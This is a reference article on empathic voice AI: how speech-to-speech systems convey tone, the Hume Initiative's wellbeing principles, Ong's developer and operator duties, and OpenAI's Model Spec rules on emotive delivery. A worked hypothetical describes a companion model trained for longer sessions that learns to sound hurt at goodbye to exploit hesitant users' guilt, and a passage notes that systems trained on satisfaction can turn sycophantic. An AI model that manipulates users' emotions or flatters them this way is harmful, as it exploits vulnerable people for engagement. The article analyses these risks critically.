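# Industry guidelines for empathic voice interfaces and emotional delivery

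## How an empathic voice interface works and who writes rules for it

An empathic voice interface is a spoken AI system that responds to emotional cues in the user's voice and varies the emotional tone of its own. Many of those cues are in prosody, which is the pitch, loudness, pace, rhythm and pauses of speech rather than its words. Businesses use these systems to take restaurant bookings, handle complaints and tutor language learners. Hume AI, which the psychologist Alan Cowen founded in 2021 after leaving Google, sells one called Empathic Voice Interface (EVI). The wider public mostly encounters voice AI through general assistants. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) reports that more than 150 million people talk to ChatGPT each week, though that figure includes plain dictation.

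A voice can soothe, hurry or flatter a listener without any change to the words. Developers, an ethics initiative with ties to one of them, and a standards body have therefore published rules on how an empathic voice interface may sound and whose interests it must serve. What these rules can achieve depends on which part of the system produces the tone of voice and who can hear it.

### One spoken turn

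*Speech-to-Speech (EVI)*, Hume AI's documentation for operators (businesses that build a product on another company's voice model), describes a single turn in a conversation. As the user talks, the operator's app streams the sound to Hume AI over an open connection. Software estimates, partly from the tone of voice, whether the user has finished or only paused. The app then receives a transcript of the user's speech, with measures of vocal expression for each sentence.

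These measures are scores on many scales at once, rather than a single label such as "sad". Hume AI's separate measurement product scores speech along 48 emotional dimensions, according to Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors. The scores describe how a voice sounds. Judging what the speaker feels requires a further inference, because a grieving person may sound calm.

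A speech-language model, which handles sound and text together, then takes in the user's words and prosody and generates both the words of the reply and the way to speak them. The app receives the text of the reply, then the audio, then a marker that the reply has ended. If the user interrupts, the voice stops.

In some newer systems, the user and the model don't take strict turns. GPT-Live, OpenAI's 2026 family of voice models, takes in and produces sound at the same time, which engineers call full duplex. Many times a second, the model either speaks, stays quiet, interrupts or calls another program. It can also make small listening sounds, such as "mhmm", while the user is still talking. OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for operators, includes a sample instruction for "a warm little laugh" after most of the user's completed thoughts. Emotional delivery, the emotion a listener hears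 in how something is spoken, can therefore begin before there is a reply to examine.

### A chain of components or a single model

The older way to build a voice system is a chain in which a transcriber turns speech into text, a language model writes a reply, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. OpenAI's *Voice agents*, another of the company's guides, still recommends the chain to operators who want to inspect or change the text between stages. They can store the transcript, run a policy check before the language model answers, and hold back the synthesiser until the reply is approved.

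If the transcriber passes on only words, the language model cannot respond to a sob or a long silence. OpenAI, whose original ChatGPT Voice worked this way, acknowledges that information could be lost between the models, and Amazon makes the same criticism about tone, prosody and speaking style. Both companies were promoting a replacement at the time, but the criticism is sound. An operator can recover some of the lost information by running a prosody analyser alongside the transcriber and sending its scores with the text.

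A chain can therefore still be empathic. Hume AI has sold its product in both forms. The first EVI coordinated separate models for transcription, language and speech, while its successor used a single voice-to-voice model. Hume AI's *Real-time voice intelligence for every application* gives response times of 900 to 2,000 milliseconds for the original and 500 to 800 milliseconds for the successor.

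That successor is a speech-to-speech model, which takes in audio and produces audio directly. Amazon described the architecture of one such model, Nova Sonic, in a 2025 technical report. A speech encoder converts sound into a form the core language model can process, and a speech renderer turns the model's output back into sound. Amazon trained the core model at every stage for both expressive speech and accurate understanding. Such a model can carry tone from input to output without converting it to text.

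| | Chain of components | Speech-to-speech model |
|---|---|---|
| The user's tone | Disappears at transcription unless a separate analyser scores it | Reaches the model as sound |
| The words of the reply | The operator can read, change or block them before any sound exists | Text may accompany the audio; checks can run while the voice speaks |
| Ways to control delivery | Choice of voice, tags or settings for the synthesiser | Choice of voice, written instructions, training |
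| Ways to inspect delivery | Read the tags, then listen to the audio | Listen to the audio |

In a chain, an operator can sometimes steer emotion in writing. ElevenLabs, a speech-synthesis company, uses text tags for this, as CzechCrunch's *Směje se uprostřed věty a mluví jako člověk* reports. Tags make a rule easier to check because a simple program can search for them. However, they record only what the operator requested, and newer synthesisers also infer some of the delivery from the text. *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) describes ElevenLabs' latest synthesiser as interpreting tone, pacing, emotion and character from context. When the synthesiser adds emotion that the operator didn't request, the written record may not show it.

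With a speech-to-speech model, the operator mostly writes instructions in ordinary language. In its starter template for GPT-Live, OpenAI asks for warm, unhurried speech that is "not overly cheerful" and tells the model to acknowledge frustration briefly, then move on to the next helpful step. Changing only the instructions can make the same synthetic voice sound very different. OpenAI's samples use one voice for both a squeaky forest sprite and the narrator of a horror story. In a guide to an earlier model, OpenAI had one spoken reply start very happy, turn sad midway and end very angry.

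Instructions like these control delivery less precisely than a numeric setting would. OpenAI warns operators that exact wording and behaviour can vary between attempts, and advises them to listen to the chosen voice with the instructions applied. An operator can show an auditor the instruction "speak softly to upset callers", but someone has to listen to the calls to know how the system spoke to those callers.

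The words are easier to follow because GPT-Live-1, the larger model in the family, supplies a transcript of the user and the text of its own replies, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). OpenAI also runs automatic checks on input and output during the call. *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for the launch, says that when a check finds a problem, the system can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, or end the conversation. These checks work on speech already under way, whereas a chain can finish its check before the user hears anything.

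### One sentence, three deliveries

If a user says in a flat voice, "My brother died on Sunday," the system might answer, "I'm so sorry for your loss." It could say those words in a bright voice, a neutral one, or a soft one that is slower and slightly lower in pitch.

Emotional expression is the emotion a synthetic voice conveys, whether or not it responds to the user's state. Both the bright recording and the soft one have plenty of it. A voice can sound bright without any reading of the user, since an operator may have asked for a cheerful assistant on every call.

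Emotional adaptation is a change in delivery in response to the user's apparent emotion. The soft recording counts as adaptation if the system would have spoken differently to a user who seemed to be in another emotional state. Emotional mimicry is adaptation in which the voice copies the user's apparent emotion rather than calming or balancing it. The user in the example spoke flatly, so mimicry would produce the neutral recording. A listener might well find that cold, even though the system would be tracking the user's voice closely.

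A single recording can't show which of these happened. The soft voice might come from adaptation, the operator's standing instruction to sound gentle, or a synthesiser's prediction based on the word "sorry". The neutral voice might be mimicry or a default. To tell these apart, someone would have to keep the user's words the same, vary the user's tone, and compare the replies. The developer or operator can run that experiment, but a bereaved user who hears only one reply cannot.

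All three recordings have the same transcript, so a classifier that reads only text can't distinguish them, and it passes the bright condolence whenever it passes the soft one. Staniszewski and Dabkowski illustrate how the same words can be delivered differently with the line "I need you to stay calm", which a doctor would say gently to a frightened patient and a game character would shout at his squad.

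The gap matters because much of the safety work on voice models grew out of work on text. For one set of tests in the GPT-Live system card, OpenAI took recordings from users who had agreed to share them, transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and evaluated that response for safety. The card includes categories such as self-harm and emotional reliance but no separate score for tone. Amazon says in the Nova Sonic report that it assesses delivery as well as content and looks for misuse of vocal tone, but it publishes no results for either. "Testing how the voice sounds" covers how a developer or an outsider might rate tone reliably.

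Products on sale tend to copy a user's pleasant emotions and offset unpleasant ones, judging by accounts of two of them. Hume AI says EVI matches the user's "vibe", such as calmness, interest or excitement, but answers frustration with an apologetic tone and sadness with sympathy. When Amazon launched Nova Sonic in April 2025, GeekWire reported that an angry caller might hear a calm, steady voice and an excited caller a more upbeat one. This approach seems sensible for a complaints line, and whether it is right for other uses is one of the questions the published rules address.

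### Which products work this way

As of late 2026, several large developers offer speech-to-speech models that they describe as responsive to tone. Hume AI documents two versions of its product. EVI 3 can generate replies by itself, while EVI 4-mini needs a supplementary language model, which can come from suppliers such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Wu and Ding (2026) write that the model recognizes pitch and pace better than its predecessor and adjusts better to users who express frustration or confusion. The same model runs Gemini Live, Google's consumer voice assistant. For an earlier model, Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists a feature called Affective Dialog, which responds to users' emotional expressions. Amazon replaced the model described in its technical report in December 2025. AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Sonic*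 describes the new model as building on the original's ability to adapt to how users spoke as well as what they said.

OpenAI's current documents focus more on timing and the style the operator sets than on reading emotion. GPT-Live has powered ChatGPT Voice since July 2026 and has been open to operators since September. OpenAI also offers the Realtime API, a separate speech-to-speech service that works directly with audio.

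Chains of separate models are still in use. ElevenLabs offers its new synthesiser for voice agents, and in October 2026 Microsoft presented a streaming transcriber and two expressive synthesisers as separate models, as Mediafax's *Noua inteligență artificială de la Microsoft îți ghicește gândurile* reports. Dessa, a voice model that Jack Dorsey's company Block unveiled the same month, is at the other extreme. Block claims to have trained it on recorded conversation alone, with no text. The News International's *Jack Dorsey’s Block launches Dessa AI voice model, but users aren’t happy* contrasts it with ChatGPT and Gemini, which the article describes as converting speech to text before replying. That description is out of date for their current live voice models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026), the model's official fact sheet, lists audio among both its inputs and its outputs,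 and GPT-Live also handles sound directly. CzechCrunch notes that nobody outside Block can try Dessa yet, so outsiders cannot verify where the emotion in its voice comes from.

Nearly all of this comes from developers describing their own products, so it is weak evidence that the adaptation works. Amazon did publish a listening test for Nova Sonic, in which outside raters judged 200 single exchanges without knowing which model they were hearing. The raters gave one overall preference covering both content and delivery, so the result cannot show whether the voice suited the speaker's mood.

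### Who writes the rules

Developers write the rules that apply most directly to the model. Some publish a behaviour specification, a statement of how a model should act that guides its training and evaluation. Developers also issue safety documents at launch, guides for operators, and terms of use. A developer can enforce its rules because it trains the model and can cut off an operator that breaks the terms. The rules constrain the developer itself much less, because it can revise them. Google DeepMind, for example, notes that it may update its model cards from time to time.

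The Hume Initiative, which has ties to Hume AI, asked outside ethicists, safety engineers, social scientists and lawyers for their views on possible uses, and published the results as *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI*. Readers can sign the guidelines to show support, but signing creates no legal duty. Guidelines like these become binding when a company writes them into its contracts. The initiative calls its recommendations "guideposts", while Contrary Research describes it as enforcing principles on Hume AI's research but does not explain how.

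Standards bodies work more slowly and involve a wider range of people. IEEE, a professional association for engineers, set up a working group on machines that imitate empathy and invited outsiders to take part. After more than three years, the members were still debating which concerns were unique to the technology. IEEE standards are voluntary, but they can become binding if a customer's contract requires them or a law refers to them.

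Only a legislature can bind a company that has not agreed to any rules. A statute applies to everyone it covers, and a regulator or court can impose penalties under it. Enforcement still requires evidence, and if a violation depended on how a voice sounded to a grieving caller, a transcript would not be enough. The regulator would need the recording from whichever company had kept one.

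## The rule that emotion must serve the user's wellbeing

The Hume Initiative's guidelines are the most complete rules for empathic AI from any organization with ties to a developer. They address what a system is for before how it sounds. Using the system must leave people substantially better off, and nobody may use their emotions to sell them things or keep them online.

### Scope and principles

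The Hume Initiative defines empathic AI as any technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion". This definition includes empathic voice interfaces but excludes a speech synthesiser that is always told to sound cheerful, because the synthesiser doesn't respond to any cues in the user's voice.

The word "designed" makes it unclear whether the guidelines cover systems that respond to emotion unintentionally. A developer might train a general voice assistant on recorded conversation, without intending to make it empathic, and find that it answers a shaky voice differently from a steady one. Ben Bland, who chaired the IEEE working group on machines that imitate empathy, said on the podcast Pondering AI that some systems may respond to something like a felt state in a person whether or not anyone designed them to. A developer could therefore claim that its model's sensitivity to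 tone was a by-product and that the guidelines did not apply, and an outsider would struggle to prove otherwise.

The Hume Initiative's *Guiding Principles* sets out six principles. The right-hand column applies each of them to a voice product.

| Principle | Requirement | What it would mean for a voice |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficence | Deploy only if the benefits to individuals and society substantially outweigh the costs | Show that people feel or live better after using it |
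| Emotional primacy | Serve emotional wellbeing; avoid treating emotion as a means to an end | Keep sales and engagement targets away from a model that hears emotion |
| Scientific legitimacy | Support claims about capabilities, costs and benefits with rigorous research | Back a claim such as "detects frustration" with studies that others can repeat |
| Inclusivity | Give different groups the benefits without extra costs for any of them | Test it with each cultural and demographic group it affects |
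| Transparency | Give people the information they need to decide about its use | Explain what happens to the sound of the user's voice, and why |
| Consent | Deploy only with the informed consent of the people it affects | Ask before analysing a caller's tone, and let the caller withdraw later |

The Initiative treats beneficence as its core principle and derives the other five from it. Benefits are increases in wellbeing and costs are reductions in it, judged from people's reports of their own feelings and from proxies such as health and progress towards their goals. The word "substantially" sets a high bar, since a voice that left callers only slightly happier would fail. But the principle gives no ratio, so a developer and a critic could read the same study and disagree about whether the product had passed.

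Consent can conflict with the other principles. The Initiative regards the people a technology affects as the best judges of whether it serves their wellbeing. Suppose a lonely man says his AI companion's possessive voice makes him happy. His opinion counts, but emotional primacy would still rule out a product that had learned to use that voice to keep him talking. The most natural reading is that a product must satisfy both principles and that consent can't excuse exploitation, although the Initiative never says this explicitly.

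### How an algorithm learns to use emotion

The argument for emotional primacy is about training. When a developer gives an algorithm people's emotional behaviour as an input and trains it towards someone else's goal, training reinforces whatever advances that goal. The Initiative's examples of such goals are purchases, habit formation and engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. If people who feel guilty buy more, the algorithm can learn to detect or cause guilt without being instructed to.

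Alan Cowen, the founder of Hume AI, gave an example in the podcast interview *Hume AI with Alan Cowen* (Giant Robots Smashing Into Other Giant Robots, 2022). An app might infer that someone is in a bad mood, perhaps because a late-night food order fell through, and choose that moment to show them a provocative comment thread. The same thread might have little effect on them another evening, but information about mood lets the app pick the moment when they are easiest to provoke.

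The Initiative says developers should decide for themselves whether a system makes people laugh more or grow less angry, and should consult measures of users' wellbeing when they do. The algorithm should not use laughter or anger to serve a third party's goal, whether a developer designed it to or it learned to on its own. Under a separate tenet, software that detects emotional cues may serve only goals that align with wellbeing, such as protecting users from exploitation or helping them understand their own emotions.

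The rule still allows developers to influence emotion. For example, the narrator of a horror story may frighten listeners who want to be frightened. The rule restricts who decides to produce an emotion and for what reason. A developer who deliberately makes customers feel guilty in order to sell to them breaks the rule because that reason is forbidden. A developer also breaks it if an algorithm learns to tease users because teasing keeps them talking, since the developer never chose to produce that emotion.

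### A voice that sounds hurt at goodbye

An invented example shows how this could happen to a voice. A company trains a companionship app to make conversations last as long as possible. When a user says, "I should get to bed," the voice replies, "Oh. Okay, good night." During training, the model tries the reply in a neutral tone and in a hurt one. Of every 100 users who hear the neutral version, 10 stay for another ten minutes, compared with 20 of every 100 who hear the hurt version. Training favours replies that make conversations longer, so the model comes to sound hurt more often.

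The model can do even better if it detects the user's tone. Suppose 50 of the 100 users sound hesitant about leaving and 50 sound brisk. The hurt tone keeps many of the hesitant users on the call but irritates the brisk ones, who all hang up.

| Delivery of "Oh. Okay, good night." | Hesitant users who stay | Brisk users who stay | Extra minutes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral to everyone | 5 | 5 | 100 |
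| Hurt to everyone | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| Hurt to hesitant users, neutral to brisk ones | 20 | 5 | 250 |

The most profitable policy is for the voice to sound hurt only with people who already find it hard to leave. Nobody at the company wrote that policy down, and the transcript is friendly in every case. In the Initiative's terms, the algorithm has learned to use these users' guilt as a lever.

To comply, the company would have to stop rewarding the model for long conversations, decide how goodbyes should sound, and check whether the users who hear them are better off in the following days. The company could find the problem fairly easily because it knows the training goal and can compare thousands of goodbyes, while each user hears only their own.

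The transparency principle would help here if developers followed it fully, because they would let people observe and study the system's behaviour. A researcher with that access could compare the replies to hesitant and brisk goodbyes, but would still need the company's records to learn whether any difference arose because the model was optimised for longer sessions.

### When the user's interest and the business's overlap

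Few products are as clear-cut as the hurt companion. The Hume Initiative's *An initiative to steer the future of AI* concedes that engagement is often a sign of enjoyment. Cowen went further in the podcast interview, saying that the signals developers optimise for today are generally good proxies for wellbeing. He objected that developers don't always know how an algorithm raises engagement, which can also come from outrage, envy, insecurity or compulsion.

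A workable reading of the rule is that a business may measure how long people spend with a voice but may not tune the voice to increase that time. Commercial pressure favors longer use. Aegis Ventures, an investor, advertises "2x Higher Engagement" among Hume AI's results, in connection with voice-based mental health coaching calls. The clients may have stayed because the coaching helped them, but the engagement figure alone is not enough to establish this. Nor is it evidence that anyone trained the voice to prolong calls.

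On a complaints line, a calm, steady voice can help an angry caller settle down and explain a billing error. The same voice might also make the caller more willing to accept a smaller refund than the company owes, and the call could sound the same in either case. In a guest post about a collaboration between Hume AI and Anthropic, McStay and Bakir list "fiduciary misalignment", or uncertainty about whose interests the AI serves, among the risks of emulated empathy, a machine's imitation of empathic understanding or response. An auditor applying emotional primacy would need to see the operator's targets as well as hear the recordings, because the rule allows a target for resolved complaints but not one for smaller refunds.

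A developer who aims directly at the user's happiness can still fail to serve the user's wellbeing. TWiT's *The Ethics of AI That Reads Your Emotions*, an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of a later interview, reports Cowen's warning that systems trained on signs of immediate satisfaction can become sycophantic, flattering people instead of helping them. A voice system rewarded when the user sounds pleased might learn to praise even bad ideas. For this reason, The Hume Initiative rejects crude remedies such as showing people funny videos and hiding bad news, and its *Measuring Well-being* ranks user satisfaction among the weaker measures of wellbeing.

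### Supported and unsupported uses

Cowen thought that principles alone would leave too much to interpretation. He said on the podcast that if a legislature wrote them into law, a judge with no knowledge of AI or emotion science might have to decide which products complied. The Initiative therefore drew up a longer list of applications it supports if the developer meets certain conditions, and a shorter list of applications it says it will never support.

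AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad?*, a copy of a 2024 Guardian article, describes conditionally supported uses in fields such as arts and culture, communication, education and health. It also describes unsupported uses under broad headings such as manipulation and deception, with examples that include psychological warfare, deepfakes and "optimising for user engagement". In 2022, Cowen also included digital assistants, photography, film and animation among the applications with guidance, and mass surveillance among the prohibited ones.

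Many possible products appear on neither list. The Initiative asks their developers to get in touch and expects the lists to grow. Hume AI was stricter with its customers. Cowen told the Guardian that it allowed them to deploy only applications on the supported list. Under that policy, a customer with a new idea has to wait for approval, whereas ordinary terms of use allow anything they don't forbid. Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* extends the Initiative's rules to every commercial application that uses the company's services.

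These lists classify products by purpose, so they give limited guidance on synthetic emotional expression. The ban on deepfakes comes closest to regulating how a voice sounds, because it would cover a convincing imitation of a real person's grief or panic. The ban on optimising for engagement covers the companion that sounds hurt at bedtime, but it would also cover a delighted voice tuned to lengthen sessions. A hurt voice in an audio drama would be acceptable as art. None of the six principles covers a machine's own displays of emotion, so a developer deciding whether a tutoring voice may sound disappointed has to reason from the pupil's wellbeing.

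Cowen told Tom's Guide's *AI voice cloning is exploding* that Hume AI had at first decided against voice cloning because of the risk of misuse. The company changed its mind after many people with legitimate uses asked for it. That is consistent with a ban on deepfakes, which forbids one use of cloned voices but not the technology itself. It also shifts the burden of preventing misuse from the developer, who could have chosen not to build the tool, to whoever checks on customers. USV's *Hume AI* (2023), a page from an investor, describes the list of unsupported uses as the company's own commitment. The reversal on cloning shows that a company can revisit its commitments when customers ask.

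### Dividing the duties between developer and operator

The Initiative addresses most of its demands to developers, which works poorly when one company trains a voice and another decides how to use it. *An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) divides the duties between the two. Ong found that only 11 of the 84 AI ethics statements collected in an earlier review mentioned emotion recognition.

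Ong makes the developer responsible for what he calls provable beneficence. The developer must show that the system measures what it claims to measure, treats groups fairly and works on people outside its training data. It must also disclose how it built the system and the system's limitations. The operator has a duty of responsible stewardship. It must set the system's purpose in advance, check actual outcomes against intended ones, protect people's data, obtain their consent and train the staff who use the system.

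Ong's insistence on a fixed purpose fills a gap in the Initiative's text. He imagines a bank that begins analysing customers' emotions "to better understand our customers". It uses the data to improve its service, then to predict who will repay a loan. The customers agreed only to the first use, and nobody has shown that the data can predict repayment. A purpose as vague as the bank's would permit almost anything, so Ong wants operators to write down a specific one and have internal overseers hold them to it.

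The framework assigns fault for the hurt goodbye more precisely than emotional primacy does. An operator that chose session length as its target failed in its duty to set a proper purpose and watch for side effects. If the developer sold a voice that had already learned to sound hurt, it failed to establish that the system was beneficial. The two duties also depend on each other. Operators usually cannot inspect or retrain the model, so Ong tells them to demand proof during contract negotiations that the model works for their own users, and to give the developer data for the test.

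Ong is less decisive than the Initiative about conflicts of interest. He considers a tool for assessing job applicants, where the employer may use an applicant's emotional expressions against them, and leaves open how to weigh the applicant's risk against the employer's benefit. The Initiative's principle of emotional primacy gives a much firmer answer, because the tool treats the applicant's expressions as a means to the employer's goal of hiring. Ong also expressly leaves out the ethics of machines that express emotion. An operator can use his framework to decide how to handle a reading of sadness in a caller's voice, but not how the reply should sound.

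### Who wrote the guidelines

Ong advises developers to submit their technology, its uses and its advertising to scientific review by third parties. If they don't publish in a journal or at a conference, he recommends at least an external board with rotating members, who could include lawyers and ethicists. Ong served on the Hume Initiative's ethics committee, so his recommendation is a fair standard for judging the initiative.

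The committee has eleven listed members. The academics and researchers are the Berkeley psychologist Dacher Keltner, Karthik Dinakar of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard Medical School, Edward Dove, who works on health law at the University of Edinburgh, and Ong. Kristen Mathews is a privacy lawyer at Morrison & Foerster. Elizabeth Adams runs an advisory company and is a fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, and Kate McCall-Kiley is from the US Census Bureau. Taniya Mishra used to direct AI research at Affectiva, which sells emotion-recognition software, and Danielle Krettek-Cobb founded Google's Empathy Lab. The other two are Bland, listed as chair of the IEEE group, and Cowen, listed as chief executive and chief scientist of Hume AI.

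The committee is knowledgeable and has varied expertise, and most of its members did not work for Hume AI, but it falls short of Ong's standard in other ways. An older Hume AI page also lists Keltner as chief scientific adviser, so at least two of the eleven members have held positions there. The committee's page gives no terms of office or procedure for conflicts of interest. No member is listed as affiliated with a consumer or patient organisation, even though, under the principles, the people affected are the best judges of their own wellbeing. Bland's seat also means that the Initiative and the IEEE group are not fully separate sources, so agreement between their texts is weaker evidence of a consensus than it might appear.

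Cowen's dual role is the larger problem. In April 2022 he was both chief executive of Hume AI and executive director of the Initiative, and he described the company as the Initiative's "sole supporter". He openly argued that clear ethical commitments attract customers, particularly when a company has no plans to do anything unethical anyway. That is a reasonable business case, but it suggests that he expected the rules to restrict Hume AI very little.

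In 2024 the Guardian wrote that appointing a safety board was becoming customary in the AI industry and that Hume AI's board included the company's chief executive, Cowen. In emailed comments in the article, Cowen said that Hume AI restricted customers to supported uses and that the Initiative welcomed feedback and would review new cases, but he did not address his own seat on the board.

The criticism is stronger against how the principles are applied than against their text. Anyone can read the principles, and some of them, such as the ban on optimising for engagement, could lose a voice company business. Independence matters more in deciding whether to add a profitable new product to the supported list, or whether an existing customer has broken the conditions. In April 2024, ntietz reported in *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI* that a Hume AI product manager had said the company,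 which also collected its customers' fees, vetted all usage for compliance with its values.

### After Cowen's move to Google DeepMind

In January 2026 Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with Hume AI and arranged to hire Cowen and several of Hume's leading engineers. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* and eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026), which calls the deal a "talent heist", both attribute the news to Wired.

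Cowen's move to Google showed how much the guidelines depended on Hume AI. They bind Hume AI's customers because the company put them in its terms of use. Google writes its own terms, and hiring Cowen does not commit it to Hume AI's. Whether the guidelines apply to the technology Google licensed depends on the terms of the licence.

Hume AI has also changed how it presents itself. The older company page listed all six principles among its values and stated that the Initiative's guidelines governed all of its work. The current About page describes the company as a supplier of data and evaluation for voice AI and mentions neither the Initiative nor the principles. It keeps a brief statement on ethical AI, which says that algorithms should follow people's emotions to serve their preferences. That is a looser aim than wellbeing, because a user who stays after a hurt "good night" has, in a sense,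 preferred to stay. However, the omissions from the About page do not release Hume AI's customers from any terms they have accepted.

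## What emotions a synthetic voice may express

The Hume Initiative's principles leave open whether a tutoring voice may sound disappointed. OpenAI addresses a voice's own expression more directly in the October 2025 edition of its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, where it asks for spoken replies that are "contextually emotive, as if they are spoken by a human" (OpenAI, 2025). Its default is an expressive voice, but its rules on intimacy, anger and comfort mostly concern the words rather than how they are spoken.

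In March 2026 OpenAI called the Model Spec both a description and a target for training and evaluation, and it acknowledged in the October edition that its production models did not yet fully match it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* summarise later revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, both largely about teenagers. Neither summary mentions voice, but the August one refers to "a few other small changes", so some of the October wording may have changed.

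### Rules about sound

The Model Spec covers both "Standard" voice, which chains separate models together, and "Advanced" voice, which is speech-to-speech. Rules about the content of spoken replies apply to both, but instructions about the nuances of sound apply only to Advanced voice. This division makes technical sense because the language model in a chain only writes text. However, the synthesiser in a chain could read a well-judged condolence in a cheerful voice without the language model breaking any rule that applied to it.

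Besides telling the model to be emotive, OpenAI says its prosody should signal a level of engagement (attentiveness) that suits the conversation. This second instruction comes at the end of a rule against condescension, which suggests that OpenAI wanted to avoid a voice that sounds bored or superior.

Another rule requires the model to keep the preset voice that the user or operator selected, though it may vary its tone, pace and vocabulary within a human speaker's range. The rule is probably meant to prevent imitation of other people. Tom's Guide's *GPT-4o voice is so good it could make users ‘emotionally attached’* lists copying a user's voice among the problems OpenAI encountered while testing an earlier model. Limiting the model to a human range excludes very little emotional expression, since people can sob, scream and purr.

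OpenAI also applies its rule against erotica and extreme gore to audio, giving "erotic or violent visceral noises" as the example. The rule makes exceptions for contexts such as science, history, news and art, so a groan in a war drama could be acceptable.

The rule on accents is harder to reconcile with the rest. The model should speak in any accent a user asks for, without caricature, and should not change the way it speaks during a conversation unless someone explicitly requests it. The sensible reading is that the model must not switch to another accent or persona without a request, because OpenAI's examples all concern accents and character voices, and under a separate guideline spoken replies should respond to shifts in tone. Taken literally, the rule would also prevent a voice that began a call cheerfully from softening when the caller mentioned a death, and it would override the instruction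 to be emotive, which OpenAI ranks lower. A grader who read the rule that way could mark a softened voice as a violation.

The examples also show that OpenAI has worked out its views on accents in more detail than its views on emotive delivery. For accents, bracketed directions describe the sound, and the same English greeting passes in a "realistic" Italian accent and fails in an "exaggerated" one. The instruction to be emotive comes with two examples, a question about an arcade game and a remark about walking a dog. In both, the bad reply fails because of its wording, since the first is too long and the second repeats what the user said. Neither example shows someone training or grading a model how an emotive reply should sound.

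### Who can change the tone

OpenAI assigns every rule in the Model Spec a level of authority, which determines who can override it. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the businesses that this reference calls operators.)

- **Root:** nobody can override the rule in a conversation.
- **System:** only OpenAI can.
- **Developer:** the operator can, with an explicit instruction.
- **User:** the operator or the user can, with an explicit instruction.
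- **Guideline:** the operator or the user can, and context alone may be enough. A request to talk like a realistic pirate, for example, lifts the guideline against swearing.

The rules on emotive delivery, prosody and warmth are guidelines, the weakest level of rule. The preset voice and the ban on erotic noises are set at system level. An operator therefore can't have the voice make erotic noises, but it can request a tone that doesn't suit the setting, such as a delighted voice on a funeral home's phone line, and the model should generally comply.

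OpenAI defends this latitude by arguing that operators who impose overly restrictive rules on users will be less competitive in an open market. The argument works fairly well for a language-learning app, since a learner who dislikes the tutor's voice can choose another app, but badly for a borrower who calls a lender about a missed payment. The borrower can't move the debt to a lender with a kinder voice, and probably won't know that anyone chose the tone.

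In one of OpenAI's examples of how an operator might use this power, a customer service operator tells the model not to grant refunds and to "use empathetic language" when it explains this to customers who complain. The operator also asks it to keep the empathy instruction private. In the reply that OpenAI approves, the model tells the customer that it cannot authorise refunds but does not mention the empathy instruction. OpenAI marks a reply that discloses both instructions as a violation.

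Politeness in a refusal isn't sinister, and human call-centre staff follow similar scripts. However, the rule that protects the instruction is at root level, while the guidelines on how warmly the model should speak are at the lowest level. A caller who suspects that the sympathy is meant to make a refusal easier to accept can't confirm it by asking. Judging the call by the Hume Initiative's principle of emotional primacy would require reading the operator's instructions, which the caller can't see.

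### From warmth to sensitive topics

The table compares the Model Spec with the GPT-Live system card. "Silent" means that the card contains nothing on the matter.

| Expression | Model Spec, October 2025: sound | Model Spec, October 2025: words and conduct | GPT-Live system card, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | Emotive delivery and attentive prosody that suit the context (guideline) | Friendly without being saccharine; a colleague rather than a close friend (guideline) | Silent |
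| Flirtation or intimacy | No erotic noises, with exceptions such as artistic contexts (system) | No relationship that undermines human ties (root) | Silent on tone; scores for sexual content and emotional reliance |
| Distress or anger | No violent visceral noises, with the same exceptions (system) | No gratuitous abuse without an explicit instruction (user) | Silent on tone; scores for hate and gore |
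| Laughter and sighs | The general instruction to be emotive (guideline) | Humour that suits the context (guideline) | Silent |
| Sensitive topics | The general instruction to be emotive (guideline) | Acknowledge feelings and avoid unrealistic reassurance (user); never encourage self-harm (root) | Silent on tone; scores for mental health and self-harm |

According to the card, OpenAI had testers probe the models for impersonation and "child-coded voice", among other problems. These concern whose voice the model seems to have rather than what emotion it conveys.

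OpenAI uses examples of wording to show how warm a reply should be. When a user dreads Monday, the approved reply suggests having something small to look forward to, perhaps a good coffee. OpenAI rejects a reply that recommends an "epic breakfast" and hype songs because it is hyperbolic. A voice could deliver the approved sentence with so much delight that it sounded just as overdone, and a reviewer who compared only the transcript with OpenAI's examples would still approve it.

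The guideline that the model should sound like a colleague rather than a close personal friend has the same gap. How close a speaker sounds depends partly on delivery. A colleague might ask "How was your day?", but the same words in a low murmur can sound like a partner's question. To apply the guideline to speech, an auditor would need recordings of both deliveries and some agreement on where to draw the line between them.

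**Flirtation and intimacy.** OpenAI's strongest rule here, a root-level one, forbids the model from forming any relationship with a user that would weaken that person's ability or wish to be close to other people. In OpenAI's example, a user confesses romantic feelings for the model. The approved reply is kind and treats the feelings as acceptable if they don't cause the user to withdraw from other parts of life. The rejected reply claims a special connection and tells the user not to worry about other people.

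Neither this rule nor the ban on erotic noises clearly covers a flirtatious tone. OpenAI accepts a "non-graphic but still steamy" story in reply to a request for an explicit one. A sultry reading of that story would contain no explicit detail and need not include erotic noises. If the user asked for the story, the reading is probably harmless. The same tone is harder to justify in a conversation about train times, but only the weak guidelines on professional and fitting speech clearly apply to it. A critic could argue that habitual flirtation breaks the root-level rule, but would need more than a single recording to show that it damaged the user's other relationships.

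OpenAI is stricter with teenagers. According to its release notes, under principles added in December 2025 for users aged 13 to 17, the model must refuse sexualised or violent immersive roleplay. A voice in immersive roleplay has to stay in character, so this rule removes one setting in which a teenager might hear a seductive or menacing delivery. In August 2026 the company clarified its principles on relational interactions with teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version of the product for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18.

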